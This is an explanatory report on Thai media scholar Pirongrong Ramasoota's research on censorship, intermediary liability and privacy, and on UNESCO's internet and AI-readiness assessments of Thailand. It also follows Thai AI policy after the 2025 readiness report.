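# Pirongrong Ramasoota, AI ethics and UNESCO's assessments of Thailand

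## Pirongrong's career and research on media, privacy and platforms

Pirongrong Ramasoota is a Thai scholar of media policy and, since April 2022, a commissioner of the National Broadcasting and Telecommunications Commission (NBTC), which regulates Thailand's broadcasting, telecoms and radio spectrum. For most of the three decades before that, she taught communication at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok. Thais go by their given names, even in formal writing, so this report refers to her as Pirongrong.

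Pirongrong comes up in discussions of AI ethics in Thailand because she speaks about AI governance as a commissioner and worked on one of the country's two assessments under UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI is a non-binding standard that sets values, principles and policy actions for governments. UNESCO uses its Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) to assess how prepared a country is to carry out the Recommendation, across five dimensions. The Internet Universality Indicators are a separate tool for assessing a country's internet. They cover rights, openness, accessibility, multistakeholder participation (whether government, business and civil society share in decisions) and cross-cutting issues, hence the short name ROAM-X.

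UNESCO names Pirongrong as a data collector for its ROAM-X assessment of 2018 to 2020, but the acknowledgements of the 2025 RAM report do not name her. The two assessments are easy to confuse, and doing so would misstate her role.

### Career

Pirongrong earned a first-class degree in English at Chulalongkorn University in 1989 and worked for a year as a reporter and rewriter at The Nation, a Bangkok newspaper. After a master's degree at the University of Hawaii, she joined Chulalongkorn's journalism department in 1992, and she completed a doctorate in communication at Simon Fraser University in Canada in 2000. These dates come from a curriculum vitae of about 2014 under the name Ramasoota Rananand, which also appears on some of her earlier papers. She later became a full professor and was a vice president of Chulalongkorn from 2016 to 2020, according to *Pirongrong Ramasoota (Prof. Dr.)*,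 a biography from the International Institute of Communications, a policy forum for regulators and the communications industry.

She was involved in lawmaking and regulation long before she became a regulator. She directed the Thai Media Policy Center, a research unit in her faculty, and the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Pirongrong Ramasoota* describes her as a commissioner in the tabling of Thailand's first public television law and its law on frequency allocation. From 2012 she sat on three NBTC boards, for content, community radio and self-regulation. She had earlier served on a media sub-committee for UNESCO's Thailand office from 2001 to 2004, and then on the working committee for a UNESCO chair on freedom of expression at her faculty.

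Abroad, she joined the boards of Privacy International, a campaign group, and Communication Policy Research South (CPRsouth), a programme that trained researchers to bring their findings into policy. She was vice chair of CPRsouth for a term. LIRNEasia, the think tank that used CPRsouth for this training, announced in *Senior Research Fellow appointed as Member of Thai National Broadcasting & Telecom* (2021) that the Thai Senate had confirmed her to the National Broadcasting and Telecommunications Commission (NBTC). On its *Thailand Archives* page, LIRNEasia writes that she "exemplifies the kind of policy intellectual" it hoped to develop. She was a senior research fellow there, so this is praise from colleagues, but her record of committee work supports it. Her time at the NBTC has included a court fight with the telecom company True, covered in The Nation's *Academics, media back telecom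 watchdog's fight against telecom giant*.

### Media reform and privacy

The oldest theme in her research is who controls the media and who gets to speak through them. In a 2007 report for the Thailand Research Fund, she examined communication rights in the country. *Communicating to the Mass on Cyberspace*, a study of free expression online, credits her with the view that poorer countries cannot win equal access to media without democratising the media. From 2008 to 2010, she worked on a project on how Thailand might regulate community radio democratically. In *Community Radio in Thailand* (2013), she sorts the country's attempts at media reform into five approaches: changing the industry's structure and rules, changing its content, founding public and independent media, teaching media literacy, and self-regulation.

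Pirongrong's work on privacy began with state surveillance. In 1998 she published a case study of bureaucratic surveillance through the Population Information Network, a Thai government system, and in 2001 an article in which she looked for a Thai idea of privacy. She describes the traditional idea as collective, with privacy belonging first to the space a family shares, whereas Western writers tend to start from the individual. This difference matters for law because data protection statutes give rights to individuals.

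From 2010 to 2012 she worked with Privacy International on a project about privacy in Asia. In 2014 she and S. Panichpapiboon published "Online Privacy in Thailand: Public and Strategic Awareness" in the *Journal of Law, Information and Science*. Thailand passed its Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA) in 2019. In February 2026 Jompon Pitaksantayothin, a researcher for LIRNEasia, wrote in the *Bangkok Post* that the PDPA and the older transparency laws together leave government agencies confused about what they may disclose.

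### Control of the internet after the 2006 coup

The Thai army overthrew Thaksin Shinawatra's elected government on September 19, 2006. In her chapter in *Access Contested* (2012), an MIT Press book on internet control in Asia, Pirongrong examined how the Thai authorities filtered political content after the coup, how the filtering affected internet operators and users, and how civil society responded. She analysed laws and policies and interviewed policymakers, regulators, activists and others with a stake in internet regulation.

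Her framework comes from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who names four forces that constrain what people do online. Law works through the threat of punishment, markets through price, social norms through stigma, and the architecture of the network by making some acts physically hard or impossible. Lessig considers architecture the most influential, but adds that law can reshape it. Pirongrong combines this with the Marxist idea of a ruling ideology, arguing that in restrictive countries, those who write the rules and build the systems also use them to promote the views of the ruling class and shut out others.

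She found three of the four forces working together in Thailand. The new cybercrime law restricted content, the network increasingly tied users to an identity, and the authorities reinforced a dominant social norm. As a result, the online public sphere that had been emerging before the coup eroded. In *Access Contested* she describes further pressure from the Internal Security Act of November 2007, which lets a command led by the prime minister and the army chief direct other officials to act or to refrain from acting. The control was not complete, and civic groups and users challenged the legitimacy of the filtering. She calls the Thai internet of those years a contested terrain.

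### How Thai law makes a platform answer for its users

Her work on intermediary liability, the legal responsibility of a platform or internet provider for what its users publish, also centres on the cybercrime law. *Debunking Intermediary Censorship Framework in Social Media via a Content Retrieval and Classification Software* (Navanopparatskul, Sinthupinyo and Ramasoota, 2013) describes how governments regain control over what users publish on forums, blogs and social networks by making those services liable for it. Her fullest account of the subject is the Thai case study in *Governance of Online Intermediaries* (Gasser and Schulz, 2015), a comparison of seven countries and the European Union from Harvard's Berkman Center.

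The Computer-Related Offences Act of 2007 came from an interim legislature that the coup leaders had installed. Section 14 makes it a crime to put certain data into a computer system:

- false data likely to harm another person or the public;
- false data likely to damage national security or cause panic;
- data that amounts to a national security offence under the Criminal Code;
- pornography that the public can reach.

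The penalty is up to five years in prison, a fine of up to 100,000 baht (about US$3,000), or both. Anyone who forwards the material faces the same penalty. Under Section 15, so does a service provider who "intentionally supports or gives consent to" such an offence on a system under its control.

Almost everything then depends on what counts as consent. A ministerial order would normally define such terms and set how long a provider has to remove a post after a warning, but the government had issued none when Pirongrong wrote. The act also does not distinguish between companies that only carry traffic and those that host discussions.

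By 2014 the authorities had prosecuted one person for intermediary liability, Chiranuch Premchaiporn, who moderated the web forum of Prachatai, a progressive online newspaper. Police arrested her in September 2010 over ten user comments that they judged insulting to the royal family. Lèse-majesté, the crime of defaming the monarchy, is a national security offence in Thailand, so the comments fell under Section 14 and their host under Section 15. Prachatai had deleted most of the comments after a police notice. Chiranuch said the forum had become too busy to keep up with after the army's crackdown on protesters in May 2010.

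The Criminal Court accepted part of her defence in 2012. The judges held that it would be unfair to expect a moderator to delete posts pre-emptively, since the law set no deadline. But the police had given notice, and one post had stayed up for 20 days. The court treated the delay as consent, convicted her, gave her a suspended eight-month sentence and fined her 20,000 baht. She could have faced up to 20 years in prison. Other forums still didn't know exactly how quickly they had to delete posts, only that 20 days was too long. Prachatai closed its forum because it could not afford round-the-clock monitoring.

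### What Pirongrong concluded about speech

Pirongrong interviewed about 20 Thai providers between April and June 2014 to see how far the effect reached beyond one forum. The sample is small and anonymous, its subtotals do not quite add up, and it lacks the big American platforms because she could not get them to take part. The army also staged another coup during the interviews, on May 22. The answers are therefore better evidence of how the law affected different kinds of company than of how common any practice was.

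Most of those she interviewed called the burden acceptable in ordinary times. The companies that ran networks or sold internet access blocked sites when a court ordered it, and most ignored requests to remove content that was harmful but legal. Only one, a state enterprise, did any filtering of its own. Sites that hosted content had never received a blocking order from a court, but several filtered frequently or always, mainly to avoid lawsuits. Lèse-majesté headed the list of what every group removed. Only one operator, a well-known discussion forum, routinely told users both before and after it took down a post.

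The gap widened after the coup. The junta ordered internet providers to monitor and halt any information that might incite unrest, and summoned 108 of them to a meeting at the NBTC's offices. The large network companies blocked more content using a system they already had. Two online newspapers and a web portal closed their comment sections. A discussion forum removed more political posts than ever before, and its users became reluctant to write any.

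Pirongrong concludes that the wording of Section 15 may be enough to chill every provider, although a single prosecution in seven years looks like leniency. She explains the contrast by the structure of the industry. State enterprises and firms that had grown up on government concessions dominated internet access and had cooperated with censorship for years, so the law posed little threat to them. The burden fell on newer and poorer sites that depended on content from users. She suspects that the authorities made an example of Prachatai because it was a dissident outlet. The mainstream press, which normally defends free speech, said little because the case involved the monarchy and few journalists saw Prachatai as one of their own.

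Comparing the case studies, Gasser and Schulz explain the mechanism through incentives. American law protects a platform whether it removes a user's post or leaves it up. In Thailand, India and South Korea, a platform faces legal risk only if it leaves the post up, so it tends to remove too much. Pirongrong's interviews support this for sites that host content, but much less for the network companies, most of which waited for a court to act.

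Gasser and Schulz also discuss how liability applies to algorithms. They cite the Thai study, along with those on Turkey and India, as evidence that software already does some of the monitoring and filtering that governments demand. They also expect problems with laws that protect a platform only while it does not select or edit content, because it is less clear whether a platform meets that condition when an algorithm picks what people see. They were writing in 2015 about filters and ranking systems, not generative AI.

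Thai law has since moved further towards removing online content. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2017* found that amendments to the computer crime law made its terms more ambiguous, and warned that a new notice-and-takedown procedure could encourage wider removals. The International Commission of Jurists, a human rights group of judges and lawyers, concluded in *Dictating the Internet* (2021) that Thai authorities had continued to abuse the law to restrict speech online. Since July 2025, platforms have had to remove specified content within 24 hours of a government notice, according to *Thailand establishes 24 hour takedown obligation for social media platforms*, by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. This rule falls under a separate emergency decree on technological crimes, and complying can spare a platform joint liability to victims of those crimes.

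The distinction missing from the 2007 act is still disputed. The Thai Netizen Network, a digital rights group whose proposals Pirongrong reported in her case study, wanted companies that only carry traffic to be exempt from liability, and others to be liable in proportion to how close they are to the content. Leankattava makes a similar case in *General Monitoring Obligations in Thailand* for a "mere conduit" principle, which would also require the authorities to weigh each takedown request on its own facts.

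## The UNESCO assessment of Thailand's internet, 2018 to 2020

Pirongrong and Arthit Suriyawongkul, a member of the Thai Netizen Network, collected the initial data for UNESCO's assessment of the country's internet, according to *Assessing Internet Development in Thailand*, a 2021 UNESCO booklet that summarises the results. Simon Ellis, an expert inside UNESCO, then developed the final report, and Misako Ito managed the project with UNESCO's Bangkok office. The English booklet misspells Arthit's name as "Artihit Suriyawingkul". The Thai edition, *การประเมินผลการพัฒนาอินเทอร์เน็ตในประเทศไทย*, spells it correctly and gives the same account of who did what.

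Pirongrong helped gather the evidence, but UNESCO does not record who assessed it or who drafted the recommendations, so the conclusions cannot simply be credited to her. A notice in the booklet attributes its opinions to "the authors" without naming them.

### How the indicators work

The first four ROAM-X categories began as internet principles that UNESCO's member states endorsed in 2015. A consortium led by the Association for Progressive Communications, with LIRNEasia among its members, then helped UNESCO turn these principles into indicators. According to *Internet Universality Indicators* (UNESCO, 2018), researchers checked whether they could find the necessary evidence in four countries, and ran partial pilots of the indicators in Brazil, Senegal and Thailand from July to September 2018. UNESCO's communication council endorsed the indicators for voluntary use that November.

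Each of the five categories contains several themes, each theme has several questions, and each question has one or more indicators, for a total of 303. UNESCO marked 109 indicators as core, for countries that lack the time or money to use the full set, and the Thai assessment covered all 109.

An indicator can be a number, such as the share of households online, or institutional, such as whether a country has a data protection law and a working agency to enforce it. It can also be qualitative, such as how the police use a law, based on research, reports and interviews. Researchers write a narrative for each category instead of calculating a score, because UNESCO designed the framework to help countries find their own weaknesses, not to rank them.

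The evidence for Thailand came from interviews, legal documents, existing studies (many of them in Thai) and official statistics, especially a 2018 household survey. Representatives of government, business and civil society commented at several meetings. UNESCO states that every conclusion rests on more than one observation or authority. But the booklet omits the number of interviews and rarely identifies the people behind a judgement, so readers can check the statistics more easily than the assessments of free speech or consultation.

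### Cheap access and the people without it

The most favourable findings are about prices and commerce. One index that UNESCO cites ranked Thailand's internet as the ninth cheapest in the world in 2018. A few large companies dominated telecoms, but users could choose from about 24 internet providers and reach all the major platforms. The volume of digital payments rose 83% from 2016 to 2018.

In assessing openness, UNESCO also looked at how the state shares information. The government had made much more data freely available, but users could run into technical problems with the datasets, and official websites gave people little chance to send officials questions or comments. UNESCO recommended more interactive websites and a policy of net neutrality, under which network companies treat all traffic alike. It also urged the government to consider competition when awarding 5G licences.

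Many people remained offline despite low prices. In 2018, 68% of households had an internet connection. More than 80% of people aged 15 to 34 used the internet, compared with fewer than 20% of those over 50. Use was lowest in the north, northeast and far south. The age and regional gaps reinforce each other because young people leave the villages for the cities and older people stay behind. Many people who were offline said in the national survey that they saw no use for the internet, which UNESCO took as a sign that they were unfamiliar with it and lacked the skills to use it.

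To improve access, the assessment therefore recommended that the government prioritize internet training for older people and pay rural subsidies to consumers instead of suppliers, so that people would have more choice. It also called for government services in minority languages such as Hmong, Karen and Khmer. Leading online services worked mainly in Thai and English, which UNESCO thought probably covered about 95% of the population.

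Some of the booklet's figures conflict. According to the chapter on openness, a quarter of individuals and a third of businesses visit government websites. According to the chapter on cross-cutting issues, only 14.1% of people over 19 do so, and only 29.6% of businesses use the internet at all. Different surveys or definitions may explain the discrepancies, but UNESCO does not reconcile them. Errors of this size would not erase the contrast between young and old, but they make the figures for online government much less reliable.

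### Who has a say, and who is protected

On multistakeholder participation, UNESCO found that Thailand had procedures for public consultation, but it found little evidence that consultation had influenced policy. Civil society groups' work on internet policy was fragmented or short-lived. Officials, companies and civic groups had met to discuss policy at a national Internet Governance Forum only once, in 2015. Since 2017, Thailand had also sent officials to international meetings less often, and those it sent were more junior.

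UNESCO proposed a national advisory board on internet governance, with support from the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society, and a policy forum at least once a year. The forum's decisions would not be binding, but its proceedings would be public so that all sides would hear each other's views. This is a modest remedy, because Thai officials could already consult people without acting on what they heard, and they could do the same with a forum.

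The cross-cutting category covers gender, children, sustainable development, security and ethics. UNESCO found no significant gap between men and women in internet access, but it did find significant online harassment and violence against women. Some Thai online services let users report copyright infringement, foul language, sedition or defamation, but had no apparent way to report harassment. Women were also scarce in some bodies that oversee the internet. In 2018 they held one of the nine seats on the NBTC, which Pirongrong joined four years later. UNESCO recommended that the government move quickly towards equal numbers of men and women in decision-making posts.

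Many Thai children start using the internet before the age of ten, but UNESCO found serious gaps in the data on their skills, their attitudes and the use of technology in schools. It found few other serious gaps in the country's statistics. It asked the authorities to collect the missing data and universities to carry out a major national study of technology in schools.

### The computer crime law

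The assessment comes closest to Pirongrong's research in its discussion of the computer crime law, a later form of the 2007 act in her case study. UNESCO's English edition describes it as a 2017 law amended in 2019, while the Thai edition puts the amendment in 2020 and elsewhere dates the act to 2007.

According to UNESCO, this law and the Cybersecurity Act of 2019 both hold providers responsible for offending content, which they must remove within seven to fifteen days. At the time of the Prachatai case, the law set no deadline.

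Some critics feared that the law limited free expression unnecessarily and weakened the right of access to information. UNESCO notes that the authorities had prosecuted people for personal conversations and remarks on social media. Civil society groups considered the checks on enforcement too weak to ensure the independence of the courts. Businesses worried that the law compelled them to monitor everything their staff and clients did online and report it to the government. In October 2019 the government suggested that businesses keep a record of all internet activity, which critics called an invasion of privacy and an administrative burden.

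Most of the providers Pirongrong interviewed in 2014 had said the law's burden was acceptable in ordinary times. This does not necessarily conflict with the later complaint, because she had asked internet companies and websites mainly about removing content. The later complaint was about surveillance and also concerned firms that only provided internet access to staff or customers.

UNESCO was more cautious in its general finding on censorship than the critics were. It saw little evidence that Thailand systematically blocked internet platforms "except during periods of major unrest", but it did find that content was censored both before and after publication. The exception for unrest matters a great deal in Thailand, as Pirongrong's studies of the 2006 and 2014 coups show.

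UNESCO's main recommendation on the law was to amend both acts to allow a public-interest defence, especially for professional journalists, and to meet international standards of press freedom. It credits the idea to Article 19, a free-speech organisation that proposed it in January 2017. UNESCO also recommended that the government minimise restrictions on expression more generally, including those in the lèse-majesté law. It asked companies to publish regular reports on official attempts to hold them liable for content and on government requests for data, and asked internet providers to tell customers about data they hand to the state.

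A public-interest defence would help a reporter in court more than it would help a small web forum that has days to decide whether to delete a stranger's post, because deleting the post would still be safer. The published recommendations also leave out the limits on intermediary liability proposed by Arthit's organisation, the Thai Netizen Network. This omission is another reason not to read the booklet as stating the data collectors' own views, even though its criticism of the law overlaps with theirs.

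UNESCO concluded that Thailand's two major problems were the digital divide and governance. It wrote that the pursuit of safety and national security had restricted dialogue between government and civil society, and that there was increasing evidence of a loss of free expression.

### Privacy before the PDPA took effect

Thailand had no general data protection law in force during the assessment. It enacted the PDPA in May 2019, modelling it on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, but when UNESCO published its results the act was not due to take effect until June 2022. UNESCO called data protection a major gap. It cited academics and civil society groups who thought Thai law protected privacy too weakly because it did not define the relevant concepts precisely enough.

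Several public and private institutions had suffered data breaches in the preceding years. Internet users had become more aware of security, particularly in private messaging and financial transactions, but many still did not know how to protect themselves. In health care, the national digital strategy covered administrative systems but not patients' access to their own records.

UNESCO recommended that the government enforce the PDPA and strengthen the authority and independence of the office that supports its supervisory committee. It also recommended that companies respond promptly when people ask to see or delete their data, and that civil society groups report privacy breaches by the government as well as by businesses. The office's independence matters because the state was itself asking companies for information about their users. UNESCO could judge only the text of the PDPA and the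 plans for it, so its findings are a baseline and don't show how the act has worked.

### AI and the revised indicators

The booklet contains no findings about AI. *Assessing internet development in Thailand*, UN Thailand's web page introducing the booklet, mentions AI only as one of the digital tools Thai businesses were adopting. The omission reflects the framework. In 2018 UNESCO described AI and algorithmic decision-making as developments that would continue to change the internet, and planned to review the indicators every five years. The assessment is therefore not evidence of Pirongrong's views on AI or of Thailand's readiness for it, which UNESCO examined separately with the RAM.

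UNESCO launched the revised indicators on December 15, 2024. By then about 40 countries had used the first version, 12 of them in Asia and the Pacific, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #77 ROAMX Indicators* (2024). Many of their researchers had found it too long. Tawfik Jelassi, UNESCO's assistant director-general for communication and information, said the new version has 63% fewer questions and 56% fewer indicators, according to Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #191 High-Level Launch* (2024). That would leave about 130 of the original 303 indicators. Webber (2024), in *Launch of revised framework*, reports 88 core indicators, down from 109.

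David Souter, lead author of both versions, said at the launch that the first had so many indicators partly to give researchers alternatives where data were missing. A shorter list is quicker to use but offers fewer alternatives. This would probably matter little for Thailand, since UNESCO had found its official statistics plentiful and of good quality.

Souter said that the revision covers environmental harm and AI in much more depth. The environmental questions deal with matters such as energy use and waste. The revision includes AI and other new technologies because they create risks and uncertainties that a country has to govern. Souter also wanted national teams to focus on answering the framework's questions and recommending changes that a government could realistically make, instead of ticking off indicators.

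UNESCO had advised Thailand to repeat its assessment after three to five years. Brazil was the first country to use the revised version, and its results suggest what a second Thai assessment could add. IGF's *Event #119 ROAM-X Driving WSIS Implementation and Digital Cooperation* (2025), a transcript from the global Internet Governance Forum, records Fabio Senne of the Brazilian research centre Cetic.br presenting early results. Brazil had adopted a national AI strategy and an AI plan, but its congress was still debating an AI law, and questions of transparency, risk assessment and safeguards for people's rights remained open. Digital policy had largely overlooked energy use, electronic waste and emissions. The full results appeared in May 2026 as Cetic.br's *Assessing Internet development in Brazil* (2026).

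## The UNESCO assessment of Thailand's readiness for ethical AI

Different Thai teams carried out UNESCO's assessments of AI and of the internet in Thailand. In the AI assessment, a national team fills in the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), a long questionnaire about a country's laws, institutions and resources. The team does not test any AI systems.

### How the RAM works

UNESCO launched the RAM in Prague in December 2022. The manual for national teams, UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), divides the questions into five dimensions:

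- legal and regulatory, including data protection, government purchasing and online speech;
- social and cultural, including inclusion, public trust, health and the environment;
- scientific and educational, covering research and teaching;
- economic, covering jobs, business spending and investment;
- technical and infrastructural, covering connectivity, standards, computing power and official statistics.

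Some questions require a number, such as research spending as a share of GDP, which UNESCO can often fill in from public databases. Others are about whether a law or policy exists, what it contains and whether anyone has evaluated it. For example, the team first reports whether the country has a data protection law, then whether people can have their data deleted, whether health data gets special treatment and whether victims of violations can get compensation.

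The manual recommends a launch event, a workshop midway and another at the end to discuss a draft. The assessment produces a country report and a roadmap of proposed changes. The team looks for gaps rather than using a formula to turn the answers into recommendations. UNESCO then draws up the roadmap in consultation with the government, to reflect the country's priorities. This probably makes the roadmap easier for officials to accept, but it also gives the government some say over which of its failings the roadmap prioritizes.

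UNESCO accepts that teams may leave some questions unanswered, and says the aim is not to rank countries. It also expects governments to repeat the assessment to track their progress. A single assessment is therefore better at showing that a law is missing than how well an existing law works.

The Nation reported that more than 70 countries were using the RAM by mid-2025, including seven of the ten then in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Indonesia presented its findings in Bangkok in June 2025. Its deputy communications minister, Nezar Patria, told the Indonesian news agency ANTARA that the process had helped build a shared understanding of different groups' needs. UNESCO (2026) scheduled the launch of the Lao report for January 2026.

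### Who assessed Thailand

The Thai project began on December 4, 2024, with an event for 168 people. The team surveyed and interviewed more than 30 institutions. It presented early findings to 114 people in February 2025 and 89 in March. In May, it held a workshop with over 100 people to check the draft. The result was UNESCO's *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). An online summary, TDRI's *Thailand AI Readiness Assessment Report 2025* (2025), is dated June 26, during UNESCO's global forum on AI ethics in Bangkok.

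According to the acknowledgements, the National Science and Technology Development Agency (NSTDA) and its electronics and computing centre, NECTEC, led the assessment, gathered the data and coordinated the agencies involved. A digital law team at the Thailand Development Research Institute (TDRI) consulted stakeholders, analysed policy and helped formulate the recommendations. The European Union provided funding.

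A search of public sources in English and Thai found no record that Pirongrong had a role in the assessment. UNESCO says it could not name every contributor, so the team may still have consulted her.

Under the manual, an independent consultant or research organisation should conduct the assessment. TDRI partly fits that description, but NSTDA is a state agency and was acting for the science ministry, which had drafted the national AI strategy with the digital ministry. NSTDA had also written one of the ethics guidelines under review.

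The team still criticised the government. It found that the annual reports on the AI strategy include too little about the strategy's limitations, and that the National AI Committee, which the prime minister chairs, has too few members from business. The team's praise for state programmes deserves more caution. In one chapter it describes "significant progress" in a training scheme that NSTDA and NECTEC help run, which had enrolled over 43,000 people, but in another it says there is little evidence about the quality or results of Thailand's AI training.

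Civil society's role in the process is also unclear. UNESCO lists it among the sectors the team consulted, but mentions only government, business and academia among those who attended the two feedback meetings.

### What the team found

Thailand had no law specifically about AI. It relied on non-binding ethics guidelines from several agencies and on general laws about data, consumers and unsafe products. The government was drafting an act to promote AI innovation that would also set up risk assessment and compensation for harm.

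Government purchasing is one example of this gap. An agency that wants to spend more than 100 million baht on a computer system needs approval from a special committee. The committee considers whether the project is technically feasible and makes financial sense, but not how an AI system might affect people's rights.

The best-known figures in the report are economic, and some are less reliable than they appear. UNESCO puts research and development spending at 1.21% of GDP, but dates this figure to 2021 in one chapter and to 2024 in another. It recommends 2.5% by 2030, about double the current share, while the government was aiming for 2%.

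In a survey by the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), a state body that promotes and oversees digital transactions, 18% of organisations had adopted AI and another 74% were preparing to. The 18% figure is more useful because "preparing" can mean many different things.

The report also cites the science ministry's estimate that Thailand is short of 80,000 AI professionals. But TDRI counted only 22,800 AI-related job advertisements in the year to March 2025, and the team itself describes the demand for AI skills as limited. The ministry's figure probably reflects its view of the economy's future needs more than current vacancies. Experienced people do seem scarce. Of about 32,000 people in data, AI and related IT roles at the end of 2024, only some 700 specialised in AI.

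Thailand did better on infrastructure, with 89.5% of people using the internet in 2024. The gap between urban areas (92.5%) and rural areas (86.9%) was fairly small. But 33 of the country's 42 data centres were in Bangkok, and most AI tools and training data were in Central Thai, although Thailand has 62 ethnolinguistic groups.

### A person refused a benefit

The PDPA gives people no explicit right to object to automated decisions, which UNESCO treats as a major gap in the law. If a government agency's software rejected a woman's application for a welfare payment, for example, the PDPA would give her no explicit right to object.

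She may never learn that software made the decision, because no law specifically requires the agency to tell her. Thailand's freedom of information law does not set out how to ask about the government's use of AI either.

If she does find out, the PDPA lets her see the data the agency holds about her and correct mistakes, which would help if the software had used the wrong income figure. She could also complain to the data protection committee if the agency had collected or used her data unlawfully.

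But the software may give weight to something irrelevant even if the data is accurate and the agency obtained it lawfully. In that case the PDPA gives her no clear way to object to the automated decision. She would have to rely on general guarantees of due process or sue for damages, and nobody has formally evaluated how well either works for harm from AI.

One of the 22 recommendations directly addresses her problem. UNESCO proposes amending the PDPA so that people can object to automated decisions and profiling that significantly affect their rights or access to services, and can appeal the results, especially in public services, credit, employment and education. The recommendation does not require that people be told when AI has made a decision, so many applicants would not know they had anything to object to.

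The team gave this recommendation low priority, with a timeline of 2025 to 2030. It does not explain how it set priorities, but every high-priority item runs to 2026, every medium one to 2028 and every low one to 2030. "Low" may therefore partly mean that the change will take longer, as amending a statute may well do.

Fourteen recommendations have high priority, including all four on investment. The four with low priority are the right to object, guidelines for ethical purchasing, support for minority languages, and research collaboration, which includes academic freedom. A framework for assessing the risks of AI also has high priority. It might lead an agency to find the fault before using the software, but it would not give the woman an appeal.

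The Thai team raised the issue of automated decisions, although the manual's questions on data protection do not cover it. The team also found that public understanding of the PDPA was poor. In one survey, 87.8% of people had heard of the act but only 3.72% understood it well. Complaints to the data protection committee tripled in a year, from 204 to 616, but the committee does not count those involving AI separately.

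### Online safety and speech

The part of the report closest to Pirongrong's research covers the removal of online content. It describes two main routes under the computer crime law. The state can seek a court order, or a user can send a notice to the platform or internet provider under a 2022 ministerial notification. Copyright law has its own procedure, which gives limited protection to companies that act quickly.

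UNESCO considers the system stronger than before because companies now have formal procedures to follow. But it reports inconsistent enforcement, little transparency and continuing doubt about which companies count as intermediaries and what they are liable for. The authorities have used takedown powers against misinformation, threats to national security, pornography, gambling and hate speech. The team warns that without narrow definitions, companies may remove too much and people may become afraid to speak. Pirongrong had found both effects among websites that hosted content in 2014.

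AI complicates this because it makes false content and scams easier to produce, and because platforms use it to decide what to remove or promote. A 2022 decree requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their algorithms, but leaves it unclear who is liable when an automated system manages the content. The government's ethics guidelines also cover AI, but few small and medium-sized platforms have adopted them because they are voluntary.

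The report's figures on misinformation show how much the state monitors, but they are poor evidence of how much misinformation Thais see. From 2019 to 2023 the government's Anti-Fake News Center tracked more than 1.08 billion suspicious messages. UNESCO writes that the centre verified 49,725 of these as false or misleading, and then that about half of the verified messages were factual and 36% false. These statements contradict each other if they refer to the same messages. The messages supposedly reached 348.8 million people, about five times Thailand's population, so the figure must count something other than individuals.

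The team points to a draft Platform Economy Act as a solution, which would give platforms different duties depending on their size and effect on society. According to a footnote, the draft had stalled by April 2025 and the government might not pursue it. None of the report's 22 recommendations deals with takedowns or intermediary liability. The closest is a proposal to teach students to resist misinformation. If the draft act fails, the team offers no other remedy for the excessive removals it warns about.

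The design of the RAM may help explain this. Its questions on speech cover whether a country has a takedown framework, when it applies and what intermediaries must do, but not how the law protects legitimate speech from removal. UNESCO's earlier internet assessment had examined free expression directly and called for changes to both the computer crime law and the Cybersecurity Act. The readiness report treats cybersecurity legislation mainly as a strength that helped Thailand rank seventh in a global cybersecurity index. By contrast, the Manushya Foundation, a Thai rights group, assessed the policy impact of both laws with a focus on human rights in its own study of Thailand's readiness for AI.

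### The Bangkok forum and the media's proposals

In late June 2025, Bangkok hosted the third UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, the first held in the Asia-Pacific region. The organisers expected more than 800 participants, according to the Bangkok Post's *Ministers pledge to make Thailand an AI learning hub*.

Several Thai media bodies, including the National Press Council, the Thai Journalists Association, the public broadcaster Thai PBS and Chulalongkorn University's Faculty of Communication Arts, prepared joint proposals for the forum. COFACT Thailand's *Summary of Proposals for the UNESCO Global Forum* sets them out. The proposals represent the position of Pirongrong's former faculty, not her own, and the document does not name her.

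The groups asked the government for a national policy framework on AI and either a new AI law or an extension of existing laws. They wanted news organisations to disclose every editorial use of AI, even spell-checking, and to leave ethical decisions, such as whether to publish violent images, to people. They also called for labels on AI-generated content and a way for the public to complain about unethical material.

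The media bodies could disagree with the readiness report about copyright. They want publishers to be able to refuse the use of their articles for training AI models, or to require a licence. UNESCO suggests that Thailand explore a copyright exception for analysing text and data in non-commercial research, education and innovation in the public interest. For commercial uses it proposes payment or licensing, which is much closer to what the media bodies want. Any dispute would therefore be mainly about where non-commercial research ends, since a model that a university trains may later become a product.

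The groups also want AI developers to train models only on reliable news sources, but they do not say who would decide which sources are reliable. This is a serious omission in Thailand, as the mainstream press's distance from Prachatai suggests. A rule meant to exclude falsehoods could also exclude unpopular reporting. Like the readiness report's recommendations, the proposals would not change takedown law.

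### Thai AI policy since the report

Most of the high-priority recommendations were due by the end of 2026. The government has acted in several of the areas they cover, though often through plans that already existed or in a different form from the one recommended.

At the forum, the digital minister, Prasert Jantararuangtong, presented a new AI Governance Practice Center, which was to train people, share policy approaches and address deepfakes and automated scams, according to The Nation's *Thailand unveils AI ethics centre, pledges major investment at UNESCO forum*. This fits the recommendation for a national centre that could later serve the region, but the recommendation cannot have prompted it, because the readiness report already describes the Practice Center.

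The largest new programme is the TH-AI Passport, which gives citizens access to more than 30 commercial AI models and a learning system. The government launched it in August 2026 and hopes to reach up to five million people. Xinhua's *Thailand launches state-backed AI access scheme after 1.3 mln sign-ups* (2026) reports that 12.4% of working-age Thais used generative AI in the first quarter of the year, below the global average of 17.8%.

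*Thailand's 1.6-bil-baht AI gamble* (The Star, 2026) reports that the scheme was controversial before it had any users. It puts the cost at 1,621 million baht, or about 324 baht (roughly US$10) for each of the five million people. The readiness report had recommended hands-on workshops for older people, poor households and ethnic minorities, particularly in rural areas. An online platform open to everyone may mostly attract people already comfortable with technology. Early sign-ups show demand, but not whether the scheme reaches the groups named in the report or teaches them much.

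Investment in data centres has outpaced regulation. UNESCO had recommended more data centres, including smaller ones outside the big cities, and more renewable energy to run them. By September 2026, people living near new sites were complaining about their effects and about competition for resources. Bangkok Tribune's *Govt rushes to formulate policy and legal framework to cope with proliferating* (2026) describes the first meeting of a new National Data Centre Policy Committee that month, amid criticism that the government had been slow to make rules. The government also promised clearer rules for AI data centres, according to Gulf Times' *Thailand moves to tighten data centre rules* (2026).

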